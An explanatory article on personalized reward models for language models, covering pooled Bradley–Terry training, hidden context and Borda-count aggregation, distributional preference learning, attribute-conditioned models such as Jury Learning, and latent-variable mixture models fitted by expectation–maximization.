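# Attribute-conditioned and latent-variable reward models for personalizing language models

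## Reward models and the context that comparisons leave out

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's answers to reflect how much people prefer them. Developers use the scores to train the language model or to pick the best of several candidate answers. An ordinary reward model, called a pooled reward model, gives an answer the same score whoever the user is. A personalized reward model predicts which answer a particular person would prefer, so developers can adapt the language model to that person.

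Researchers build personalized reward models in two main ways. An attribute-conditioned reward model receives stated facts about a person, such as age, country or politics. A latent-variable reward model infers a person's tastes from their past choices and stores them as a type or a list of numbers. Both designs are meant to address a gap in the data used to train ordinary reward models. This data records what people chose, but seldom who they were or why they chose it.

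### From comparisons to a reward

After its initial training on large amounts of text, a language model can do little more than continue the text it receives. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual recipe for turning such a model into an assistant, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first train the model on questions paired with good answers. Next they collect comparisons, each a judgement that one answer to a prompt is better than another, and train a reward model on them. The language model then writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The people who supply the comparisons, called raters, may not be the same people as the users of the finished system.

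Developers usually make the reward model out of a language model too. They add a small layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of an answer into a single number, r(x, y), for the answer y to the prompt x. Raters never report such a number. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952, connects it to their choices:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

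The logistic function σ converts a gap in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, a gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2.2 gives it 90%. The gap equals the log-odds of the choice, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the chance that a rater picks y and the chance that the rater picks y′. Because the predictions depend only on gaps, adding ten points to every answer's reward would not change them.

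Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. With y⁺ for the answer the rater chose and y⁻ for the one the rater rejected, it minimizes this loss:

Loss = −Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), summed over all comparisons

A comparison adds about 0.1 to the loss if the reward model scores the chosen answer 2.2 higher than the rejected one, and about 2.3 if it scores the chosen answer 2.2 lower. Training therefore changes the model most where its scores disagree with the raters' choices.

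The finished reward model can steer a language model without any further training: the language model drafts several answers and the system shows the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N sampling. For training proper, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the standard objective, which is the average reward minus a penalty:

average r(x, y) − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

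The KL term measures how far the new model's answers drift from those of the starting model, and β sets how much drift the developer tolerates. At the exact optimum, an answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(β·r). A large β can therefore turn a small difference in reward into a large change in behaviour.

This later training no longer relies only on comparisons. Developers increasingly reward correctness directly when a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics. Lambert sees preference training as the method for qualities that are harder to quantify, above all style. Reasonable people also disagree about these qualities.

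### Disagreement and error

A typical row in a comparison dataset contains a prompt, the answer the rater chose and the answer the rater rejected. Everything else that shaped the choice is hidden context, a term from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023). Hidden context includes the rater's values, goals and knowledge when the reward model does not receive them as input, and the rater's instructions when they differed between raters.

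For example, suppose raters compare a brief answer with a detailed answer to the same question. Type A raters, who make up 60% of the total, choose the brief answer 90% of the time. The other 40% are type B and choose it 10% of the time. The dataset does not record each rater's type.

| Raters | Share of raters | Choose the brief answer | Reward of brief minus detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 60% | 90% | about +2.2 |
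| Type B | 40% | 10% | about −2.2 |
| Pooled | 100% | 58% | about +0.32 |

The pooled rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and the log-odds of 58% are about 0.32. A pooled reward model with unlimited data would converge to that reward gap, which represents a mild preference for brevity that neither type has. The gap is also smaller than the average of the true gaps, about 0.44, because the logistic function flattens at its ends, so pooling the choices gives strong preferences less weight. The pooled model would always predict the brief answer and be right 58% of the time, while a model that received each rater's type would be right 90% of the time.

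Optimization then makes the results worse for type B users. If the starting language model writes brief and detailed answers equally often, training raises the share of brief answers to 58% with β = 1, 83% with β = 5, and 96% with β = 10. Best-of-N sampling would show the brief answer whenever both kinds were among the drafts. Type B users, two-fifths of the population if users resemble raters, would get an answer they reject nine times in ten.

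The pooled data would look the same if all raters were alike and each chose the brief answer 58% of the time. The reward gap of 0.32 would then be correct for everyone, and personalization would add nothing. Similarly, a pooled rate of 50% can come from one rater who picks at random or from two perfectly consistent raters who always disagree. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, distinguish inconsistency from the divergence of rational preferences. The Bradley–Terry model allows for inconsistency, since it predicts probabilities rather than fixed choices, but it assumes that one reward function underlies all the choices. Pooled data cannot separate the two cases, although Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each rater can do so under mild conditions.

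Raters can also be consistently wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that two reasonable raters may disagree, and that a rater may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues include noisy and irrational choice in their formal definition of hidden context, which is convenient for proofs, but personalization has to separate preference from error. A taste for brevity and a habit of trusting confident falsehoods both appear in the data as patterns of choices, but only the taste for brevity is a reason to give that person more of what they chose.

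### How pooling settles a disagreement

With two answers, pooling amounts to a majority vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with more than two, ordinary preference learning ranks answers exactly by Borda count, a voting rule, whatever the hidden context may be. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats a candidate answer drawn at random.

This follows from the training loss. When the loss is at its minimum, the reward model's predicted win rate for each answer, averaged over all its opponents, must equal that answer's average win rate in the data. If the predicted average were lower, raising the answer's reward would reduce the loss. The predicted average rises with an answer's own reward, so the answer with the higher observed average must get the higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality between predicted and observed averages back to the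 mathematician Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry's own work.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a chatbot that advises American high school students on college admissions. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content. If 20% of students have low incomes and gain 10 points from the information, while the other 80% are mildly annoyed and lose 1 point, the average benefit of showing it is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2 points. But the comparisons record only which option each student prefers, not how strongly, so the information wins just 20% of them and the pooled reward model scores it about 1.4 below the alternative.

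Borda count can also pass over a majority's strong preference. In a second example from the same paper, 60% of raters value a divisive answer at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Meanwhile, 90% value a mild answer at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values a plain answer at 2. The divisive answer has the highest average value, 6 against 2.8 for the mild answer and 2 for the plain one, and beats each rival in 60% of comparisons. But the mild answer beats the plain one 90% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.60, compared with 0.57 for the divisive answer (each answer counts as tying with itself). The reward model therefore ranks the mild answer first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists among Borda count's known weaknesses that it can reject an option that wins every head-to-head contest. Halpern and colleagues describe a general tendency to favor broadly accepted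 options over strongly supported ones, which critics associate with bland results.

That tendency is not always harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. They also warn that a system that gave full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The theorem assumes idealized conditions: unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a separate, freely adjustable score for each answer. Borda count therefore describes what pooling tends to do, but not exactly what any deployed system does. Real reward models share parameters across all answers, and Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, when rewards are linear in fixed features of the answers, this sharing can reverse the order of two answers that every rater ranks the same way.

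A better algorithm would not solve the problem with the same data. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct two populations that produce identical comparisons. In the first, half the raters value one answer 3 points above its rival and the other half value it 1 point below. In the second, half value it 1 point above and the other half 3 points below. Raters choose each answer half the time in both populations, but the first answer's average value is 1 point above its rival's in the first population and 1 point below in the second. Average value is therefore not identifiable here, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it. Direct preference optimization removes the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on comparisons, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that it has the same aggregation problem, because it still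 includes no theory of whose preferences count.

### Predicting a range of rewards

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose is to stop forcing each answer into one number. Their method, distributional preference learning, predicts a distribution of rewards for each answer, which represents how its value varies with the hidden context. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s. When a rater prefers y to y′, the loss is

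−log Φ((μ − μ′) / √(s² + s′²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and μ′ and s′ belong to y′. A categorical version instead spreads probability over ten fixed reward levels. A summary measure, r², gives the share of the variation in reward that the prompt and answer account for. The remainder is the part that the method attributes to hidden context.

To test the method, the researchers used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which raters had judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The prompts largely revealed which standard applied, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. Reward models trained on the mixture did not receive the standard as input. In the mean-and-spread version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone, but it fell to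 0.53 for the two combined, which showed that the method had detected the conflict between the standards.

Using the predicted spread could also make a reward model less likely to prefer harmful replies. The researchers took prompts that others had designed to trick chatbots into harmful replies, and counted how often a reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data did so for 25.1% of prompts. The categorical version did so for 32.1% when the researchers used its mean score, but for 13.4% when they scored each reply near the bottom of its predicted range. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2% either way, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. These results come from trained reward models, but the hidden context was a labelling standard that the researchers had mixed in, partly with machine-made labels, so the experiment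 did not measure disagreement among people.

The method has two limits when applied to the brief and detailed answers. First, the loss depends only on the ratio of the gap between the means to the combined spread. A pooled rate of 58% gives a ratio of about 0.20 for this pair, which fits a small gap with a narrow spread as well as a large gap with a wide one. Comparisons with other answers are needed to determine which is right, and Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open under what conditions the method recovers the true distribution. Second, the method treats both inconsistency within raters and disagreement between them as hidden context, so a wide spread may come from either.

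The other limit, which would remain even if the predicted distributions were perfect, is that the input is still only the prompt and the answer. A type A user and a type B user therefore get the same prediction. It could show that users are sharply divided over the brief answer, but not which side a given user is on. Scoring by the bottom of the range would favour an answer that few people dislike and give it to everybody. That is sensible for avoiding harmful replies, but it doesn't help when users disagree about length. Poddar and colleagues also argue that the method captures uncertainty about rewards but cannot accurately predict the reward for a particular user.

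### Two ways to supply the missing context

To predict a particular user's preferences, a reward model needs some information about that user in its input. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) presents a user-conditioned Bradley–Terry model alongside the ordinary one. The user-conditioned model adds an argument to the rewards on both sides of the comparison and keeps the same form of training loss. If that argument were the rater's type, the reward model in the example could learn a gap of +2.2 for type A and −2.2 for type B. In practice, the developer doesn't know the type, and the two families of personalized reward model differ in what they use in its place.

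An attribute-conditioned reward model computes r(prompt, answer, attributes), where the attributes are facts recorded separately from the comparisons, such as a person's age, country or answer to a survey. If the developer has these facts about a user, the model can adjust to that user from the first prompt. How much the model improves depends on how well the attributes predict what people want. If every age group had the same mix of 60% type A and 40% type B raters, adding age would leave the gap at 0.32 in every group, and the reward model would be no more informative than before. If an attribute only partly predicts a rater's type, the pooling described above continues within each group.

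A latent-variable reward model computes r(prompt, answer, latent), where the latent is an unobserved type or vector that the model infers from a person's own comparisons. Poddar and colleagues' variational preference learning is one such method, and *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) is a more recent one. These methods need no demographic data, but the developer must be able to tie several comparisons to the same person. Nam and colleagues note that most real datasets lack user identifiers, partly for privacy, and that a reward model built around known users' identities would not extend easily to new users. When a new user has made no comparisons, the model has no data from which to infer their latent, a problem known as cold start. Because the latent summarizes choices, it can also reflect a person's mistakes as well as their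 tastes.

The two kinds of input can also be combined. *P-GenRM* (2026) includes a prompt that has a language model predict which of two new answers a user would prefer, given the user's basic demographics and previously preferred answers. This judge follows instructions and isn't trained on comparisons to weigh the demographics, so its behaviour is only indirect evidence about a trained reward model. Much of the research on the harms of personalization is indirect evidence for a similar reason, because it has studied language models that read a user's profile and tailor their answers to it.

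The choice between attribute-conditioned and latent-variable reward models depends partly on how much of the hidden context each recovers, meaning how closely it can predict a person's real preferences from a few recorded facts or a few past choices. It also depends on the harms each can cause. Using stated attributes can lead to stereotyping, in which the system treats a person as the average member of a group instead of relying on evidence about that person. Inferring preferences can also lead to stereotyping if the inferred types merely stand in for groups. Both approaches also risk sycophantic tailoring, in which the system adapts an answer to a person's beliefs or wish for approval when it should have corrected or disagreed with them.

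## Reward models conditioned on stated attributes

An attribute-conditioned reward model computes r(x, y, a), where a stands for the person's stated attributes. Each training comparison comes with the attributes of the rater who made it, and the loss includes them in both rewards:

Loss = −Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺, a) − r(x, y⁻, a)), summed over all comparisons

The model scores a response identically for any two people with the same attributes, even if their past choices differ. Because only differences in reward between responses matter, it has to learn how attributes and content interact, such as how much more an older user values detail than a younger one does.

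### Facts, attitudes and declared preferences

Stated attributes differ in how directly they indicate which of two answers a user will prefer. Demographic facts, such as age, race or country, are linked to that choice only statistically. An attitude, such as the opinion that toxic comments are a serious problem, is highly relevant to some prompts and barely relevant to others. A declared preference, such as "I like short answers", indicates the choice almost directly, although the same person may want more detail about a medical diagnosis. *P-GenRM* has separate judge prompts for a user's basic demographics and for a self-description, which can include preferences in the user's own words. Datasets often list political leaning and the importance of religion under demographics, though both are closer to attitudes.

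Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, use the term "persona sparsity" for attributes that do not bear on the question. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for instance, reveals little about what they like to drink. They gave language models a description of a person and asked which of two responses came from that person or suited them better. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested overall, was right 95% of the time on a set of Reddit posts in which one response openly reflected the description, as a mention of loving hiking would for a person who enjoys outdoor activities. On reactions to distressing news articles, where the description had little to do with the response, GPT-4 was right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Dong and colleagues consider the Reddit task closer to checking whether one sentence follows from another than to personalization.

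### Jury Learning

An influential design for combining text with facts about raters comes from content moderation. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) trained a system to predict how toxic each rater would find a social media comment, on a scale from 0 to 4. The system predicts ratings of single comments, so it is not strictly a reward model, but a reward model could use the same architecture with the comparison loss. The training data contained five ratings for each of 107,620 comments, from 17,280 people in the United States. When any rating of 1 or more counted as "toxic", raters disagreed with each other 36% of the time.

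The prediction for one rater and one comment combines three learned representations, each a list of numbers:

- **The text.** BERTweet, a language model trained on English tweets, converts the comment into numbers that reflect its content. The system has to judge comments that nobody has rated, so everything it knows about a comment must come from the wording.
- **The rater's attributes.** Each category, such as a particular race, age range or political affiliation, has its own list of 32 numbers. The system learns them from the ratings of everyone in the category, which helps when each person has rated only about 20 comments.
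- **The rater's identity.** Each individual also has a list of 32 numbers, which the system learns from that person's own ratings. It captures how the person differs from others with the same attributes.

A neural network joins the three lists, multiplies parts of them together, and outputs the predicted rating. The multiplication allows an attribute to matter for some comments and not for others.

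The operator, such as the moderator of an online forum, next decides whose ratings should count by specifying attributes for each seat on a twelve-person jury. For example, the jury might have six women and six men, with a set number of seats for each racial group. The system randomly draws raters who fit the seats, predicts each one's rating and averages the twelve predictions. It repeats the draw 100 times and reports the median of the 100 averages, which limits the influence of an unusual jury or of bad predictions for a few raters. The spread across juries shows how much the result depends on which members of each group are drawn.

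Jury Learning is partly a latent-variable model, because it infers the 32 numbers in each learned identity from past ratings. These identities account for most of its improvement over a text-only model, which missed an individual's rating by 0.90 points on average. Adding attributes reduced the error to 0.81, and adding identities as well reduced it to 0.61. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, note that Gordon and colleagues did not test identities without attributes, so these figures don't show whether attributes still help once the system has learned about the individual.

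A personalized reward model would face two difficulties that a jury avoids. First, jurors have already rated comments, but a new user has no learned identity, so the error of 0.81 is the more relevant figure for that user. Second, the model serves one person, so its errors aren't averaged out across a panel. For panels of ten raters, the full system's predicted average was off by only 0.27 points because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled.

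### Predicting ratings from a written description

In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) used the same dataset to test whether a model could predict individual ratings without tracking individuals. They described each rater's attributes in sentences placed before the comment. One sentence might describe a white woman aged 55 to 64 with a bachelor's degree who is politically independent, and another might give her survey answers, such as which social media she used, whether she had seen toxic content and whether she considered it a problem. From the whole text, RoBERTa, a language model that can use what it has already learned about such words, predicted a rating from 0 to 4.

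The table gives each study's average error in predicting one person's rating. The studies used slightly different demographic facts, as Fleisig and colleagues also included sexual orientation and transgender status.

| Input in addition to the comment | Gordon and colleagues | Fleisig and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Demographic facts | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Survey answers | not tested | 0.79 |
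| Demographic facts and survey answers | not tested | 0.69 |
| Demographic facts and rater identity | 0.61 | 0.85 |

Fleisig and colleagues found that a few survey answers improved predictions as much as the full demographic profile, and that using both improved them more than either alone. Adding a rater's ID made predictions worse, probably because RoBERTa processed it as an arbitrary code in the text. Jury Learning instead trained a separate embedding for each rater.

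The researchers then looked for a smaller set of questions. No single attribute brought the error below 0.87, about the same as with text alone. The most useful attribute was the rater's opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem, followed by race. A model with those two attributes and the rater's social media use had an error of 0.79, the same as with all the demographic facts but well above the 0.69 with demographic facts and survey answers combined. A developer could therefore replace most of the demographic questions with less intrusive ones, but asking only three questions would be less accurate than asking the full set.

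The dataset came without rater identities, so Fleisig and colleagues assigned one to each distinct set of answers. Fewer than 9% of those sets belonged to more than one rater, so a complete profile usually identified a single rater. Because the researchers split the data by comment, many raters probably appeared in both the training and test sets. A model could then use a full profile to recognize an individual's habits instead of learning how attributes relate to opinions, which may explain some of the gain from combining all the attributes.

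The system also decided whose opinion mattered for each comment by using a second language model, GPT-2, to guess which group the comment targeted. It then predicted the ratings of raters who belonged to that group. This reduced the error in predicting the group's average rating from 0.76 to 0.59, but GPT-2's guess matched the full list of targeted groups for only 58% of the 100 comments that the researchers checked by hand.

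### Attribute lists in a judge's prompt

Developers can now skip this training and use a general-purpose language model as a judge, with the attributes in its prompt. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) used a template to present a text to a model and ask how "a person of" the listed attributes would rate it. Like the judge in *P-GenRM*, a model prompted this way has not been trained on comparisons to weigh the attributes. Its predictions for a 60-year-old conservative come from associations in its general training, which may not match how 60-year-old conservatives choose.

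Kamruzzaman and colleagues tested five open models, small by current standards, as judges on five rating tasks, using every combination of up to nine attributes. Agreement with human raters usually peaked at one to three attributes and fell with the complete list. On toxicity, including LGBTQ status and political affiliation in the prompt raised Mistral-7B's agreement from 0.28 to 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On politeness, adding race lowered another model's agreement from 0.35 to 0.25. Luck may explain part of the peak, since the researchers compared the best of many short lists with a single complete one. Even so, for most models the complete list did significantly worse on toxicity than the best short one.

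A judge can also score well without using the attributes. Dong and colleagues found that GPT-4 identified the answer a person preferred 73% of the time on PRISM, a collection of chats between language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries. By their counts, its accuracy was still 73% when they cut the description of the person down to its least important feature. GPT-4 was apparently recognizing answers that most people would like. The description mattered more in other tests, raising GPT-4's accuracy from 59% to 63% on questions from American opinion surveys and the accuracy of Cohere's Command R+ from 67% to 72% on PRISM. A personalized judge's accuracy therefore means little unless it is compared with that of the same judge without the attributes.

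The attributes may be the main constraint on accuracy. On 300 of the survey questions, human judges who read the same descriptions were right 63% of the time, and GPT-4 62%. When Dong and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to rate its certainty from 1 to 100, it was right about 80% of the time on survey questions where its rating was at least 80, but those were only 16% of the questions.

Adding a description to the input of an existing reward model appears to do even less. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested openly available reward models on multiple-choice opinion surveys. She converted their scores into a distribution over the answers and measured how closely it matched a given group's answers. She then added a description of the group to the prompt as a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question with its answer. The standardized effects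 were small (0.06 to 0.15), and most of the reward models matched the groups better without the description. But these were pooled reward models, and nothing in their training linked a description of a person to that person's choices, so the result doesn't show how a reward model would behave after training on comparisons with attributes attached.

### The average person with the same attributes

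With unlimited data, an attribute-conditioned reward model learns the choice rate among raters who share the same attributes. For the brief and detailed answers in the earlier example, that rate is

P(brief | a) = 0.9 × P(type A | a) + 0.1 × P(type B | a)

provided that the attributes tell the model nothing beyond a rater's type. The learned reward gap is the log-odds of this rate. Conditioning on attributes thus divides the raters into smaller pools, and the Borda-count result of Siththaranjan and colleagues applies within each one if there are more than two answers.

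Suppose half the raters are younger and half are older, and 70% of the younger raters and 50% of the older ones are type A. The overall share of type A is still 60%.

| Raters | Type A | Choose the brief answer | Reward of brief minus detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 70% | 66% | about +0.66 |
| Older | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Pooled | 60% | 58% | about +0.32 |

A difference of 20 percentage points between age groups would look substantial in a survey report. To see how much it reveals about individuals, count type A as 1 and type B as 0 and split the variance into two parts:

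Between age groups: ½ × (0.7 − 0.6)² + ½ × (0.5 − 0.6)² = 0.01

Within age groups: ½ × (0.7 × 0.3) + ½ × (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.23

The total variance in type is 0.24, and age explains 0.01 of it, or about 4%. The remaining 96% is among people in the same age group.

Conditioning on a rater's age does not improve accuracy, which stays at 58%. For younger raters, the brief answer is still the better guess and is right 66% of the time. For older raters, either guess is right 50% of the time. The predicted probabilities do improve, because the model now predicts 66% for younger raters and 50% for older ones instead of 58% for everyone. This lowers the average loss per comparison from 0.680 to 0.667. A model given each rater's type would reach 0.325, so age provides about 4% of the possible improvement.

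Even a modest change in predicted probabilities can affect users once a developer trains a language model on the rewards. With β = 5 and a starting model that writes brief and detailed answers equally often, pooling gives everyone a brief answer 83% of the time. Conditioning on age gives younger users a brief answer 96% of the time and older users 50% of the time. If users resemble raters, 60% of them get the kind of answer they prefer more often than under the pooled model. These are the younger users who prefer brief answers (type A) and the older users who prefer detailed ones (type B). The other 40%, including younger users who want detail, get their preferred kind less often.

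Studies of real ratings often report only the difference between group averages. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) reports that men rated language models' answers as 18% less toxic than women did. That figure alone does not show how much men's and women's ratings overlap, and therefore how well gender predicts one person's rating. Assuming that a group average describes each member is called the ecological fallacy. Studies disagree about how much real attributes explain. Orlikowski and colleagues found no significant gain from single attributes once a model represented individual raters, while Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, report gains from combinations of attributes.

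Adding attributes can explain more of the variance, but it leaves fewer raters in each pool. In the data Fleisig and colleagues used, most complete profiles matched a single rater, leaving no group to average over for those profiles. A model then has to use information from people with similar profiles, and Gordon and colleagues warn that relying on it too much can erase the distinct views of small groups.

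### Advantages and costs

Stated attributes are most useful at cold start, when a latent-variable model has no comparisons from the user. How much they help depends on which attributes the developer knows. A declared preference for short answers would remove most of the uncertainty in the example above, while age would remove very little.

Users and developers can also inspect the inputs. A user who sees that the system has recorded the wrong country can correct it, and a developer can change one attribute to see how it affects the scores. Gordon and colleagues automate a similar check by searching for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. These checks show an attribute's effect, but they don't explain why the network treats the attribute as it does.

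Attributes also let an operator decide openly whose views count. Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to compose juries for a hypothetical platform, and analysed the juries of 16 of them. On average, the share of non-white members in these juries was 2.9 times that among the dataset's raters. The juries reversed about 14% of a standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that divided the raters more than usual. An operator can also leave out a group whose views are inconvenient, and the researchers warn that a platform could blame the jury for decisions the platform is responsible for. They recommend that organizations publish their juries' composition.

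The main drawback is that someone must collect personal data. Facts such as sexual orientation can expose people to discrimination, and a detailed profile can identify a person even without a name. Less intrusive questions reduce the problem but do not remove it, because the answers can still partly reveal facts the developer chose not to ask about. For example, Fleisig and colleagues point out that the social media a person uses may be correlated with age.

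The developer must also choose the categories before collecting any ratings. The model cannot learn a distinction that the form leaves out, and raters who fit none of the options have to pick a wrong one or leave the question blank. If the developer later realizes that patience or expertise matters more than age, the existing raters have to answer new questions. Gordon and colleagues suggest using the ratings themselves to find groups of like-minded raters, which would remove the need to choose categories in advance. Rare combinations of attributes are another difficulty. The test data for Jury Learning included more than 11,000 raters but only 54 conservative Hispanic men.

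## Inferring preference types from comparisons

A developer who has no facts about the raters, or doubts that those facts matter, can group them by their comparisons instead. Raters who repeatedly make similar choices probably want similar things. A latent-variable reward model can sort them into a few preference types, each with its own reward function, so the developer doesn't have to decide in advance which traits, such as age or patience, matter. But the developer needs several comparisons from each person and has to work out afterwards what the types represent.

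### The mixture model

The standard tool for this is a mixture model. With K types, it has K reward functions, r₁ to r_K, and a share πₖ of the population for each. People of type k choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with the rewards rₖ. A person keeps the same type from one comparison to the next, so the probability of everything that person i chose is

P(choices of person i) = Σₖ πₖ × Πⱼ σ(rₖ(xⱼ, yⱼ⁺) − rₖ(xⱼ, yⱼ⁻))

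where j runs over the person's comparisons and k over the types. Training looks for the rewards and shares that make all the raters' choices most probable.

The formula multiplies the probabilities of a person's choices together before averaging over types, so the model can use the pattern across those choices. If the dataset does not record who made each comparison, the product has only one factor, and the formula reduces to a weighted average of K Bradley–Terry probabilities. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, give the mixture in this single-comparison form and call such models "notoriously difficult to analyze".

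Bayes' rule turns the same quantities into the probability that person i belongs to type k:

qᵢₖ = πₖ × Πⱼ σ(rₖ(xⱼ, yⱼ⁺) − rₖ(xⱼ, yⱼ⁻)) / P(choices of person i)

The model predicts the user's next choice by averaging the predictions of the K types, weighted by qᵢₖ. For a user with no comparisons, qᵢₖ equals the population share πₖ, and the prediction is no better than the pooled one.

### What one earlier choice reveals

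In the running example, 60% of people are type A and choose the brief answer 90% of the time, while the rest are type B and choose it 10% of the time. Suppose the model has already learned these figures, and a new user picks a brief answer. The probability that the user is type A becomes

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.54 / 0.58 ≈ 93%

Each further choice of a brief response multiplies the odds of type A by nine, and each choice of a detailed one divides them by nine.

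| Earlier choices | Probability of type A | Probability of choosing brief next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 58% |
| Brief | 93% | 84% |
| Detailed | 14% | 21% |
| Brief twice | 99% | 89% |
| One of each | 60% | 58% |

After one choice, the best prediction is that the user will choose the same kind of answer again, which is right 82% of the time, compared with 58% for the pooled model. Two earlier choices raise accuracy only to 83%, because picking one answer of each kind gives no information about the user's preference type. Three raise it to 88%, close to the maximum of 90%. In the earlier version of this example, knowing the user's age did not improve accuracy.

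This result depends on the favourable assumption that both comparisons involve the same taste. If the earlier choice had been between a formal and a casual answer, and the two types did not differ in that taste, the probability of type A would have stayed at 60%. Accuracy would average 70% if half of users' earlier comparisons were about length and half about something unrelated. Real prompts vary widely, and even a person's taste for length may change with the subject. The example also gives the model the correct types and their shares, which it has to learn in practice.

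The update also doesn't distinguish mistakes from preferences. If a user picks a confident falsehood over a hedged truth, the update raises the probability of the type that makes such choices most often, and the model then predicts more of them from that user.

### Learning the types

Learning the types involves a circle. The model needs the reward functions to work out each rater's type, and it needs the raters' types to train the reward functions. Expectation–maximization, a general algorithm for data with unobserved categories, gets round this by alternating between the two tasks:

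1. Start with K different reward functions and a guess at the population shares.
2. In the expectation step, compute qᵢₖ, the probability that each rater belongs to each type, from the current rewards and shares.
3. In the maximization step, set each type's share to the average of qᵢₖ over all raters. Then retrain each reward function on everyone's comparisons, giving rater i's comparisons the weight qᵢₖ.
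4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probability of the data stops rising.

The retraining in step 3 minimizes the usual loss with these weights added:

Loss for type k = −Σᵢ qᵢₖ Σⱼ log σ(rₖ(xⱼ, yⱼ⁺) − rₖ(xⱼ, yⱼ⁻))

Suppose a very large number of raters each make three choices between a brief and a detailed answer. The table shows the algorithm's steps from a poor starting guess.

| | Share of first type | First type chooses brief | Second type chooses brief |
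|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| After one round | 57% | 86% | 21% |
| After two rounds | 58% | 90% | 14% |
| True values | 60% | 90% | 10% |

If both types had started at the same rate, they would have stayed identical, since every rater would have fitted both equally well. In larger problems the algorithm can also settle on a solution that no small change improves, even though a better one exists, so developers usually run it from several starting points. They also have to choose K, the number of types, typically by checking which value best predicts held-out comparisons. The algorithm doesn't name the types, so a person has to interpret each one from the preferences it represents, and a type may turn out to correlate with membership in a social group that nobody entered as an attribute.

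The method predates language models. *Latent Preference Bandits* (2025) credits Vigneau and colleagues with fitting Bradley–Terry models to hidden groups by expectation–maximization in 1999. It also describes a shortcut when people have rated options on a scale, which is to cluster people with similar ratings and then fit one Bradley–Terry model to each cluster.

Developers can use learned types even if they never find out which type a given user is. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), an early example, presents a proof that a single reward function cannot represent groups with conflicting preferences. Separate reward functions do not finish the job when everyone will use the same language model, because the developer still has to combine them. The method trains the language model to do as well as possible for the worst-served group, maximizing

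minimum over groups k of [average rₖ(x, y)] − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

If type A values brief answers at +1.1 and detailed ones at −1.1, and type B has the opposite values, the optimum is to write each kind half the time. This keeps the majority's taste from crowding out detailed answers, as it did under pooling, but everyone still gets the kind they dislike half the time. The outcome also depends on how the developer decides to put the groups' rewards on a common scale, which the comparisons cannot determine. Adding 5 to all of type B's rewards would leave its predicted choices unchanged, but type A would then always count as worst served, and the model would write brief answers for everybody.

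### Separating disagreement from noise

If each rater makes only one anonymous choice, the mixture of types A and B is indistinguishable from a single noisy type that chooses the brief answer 58% of the time.

With two choices from the same rater, the mixture and the single type predict different rates of agreement between the choices:

Two types: 0.6 × (0.9² + 0.1²) + 0.4 × (0.1² + 0.9²) = 0.82

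One noisy type: 0.58² + 0.42² ≈ 0.51

A few dozen raters would usually be enough to tell 82% from 51%. Repetition works because each person's random variation averages out, leaving their lasting preference.

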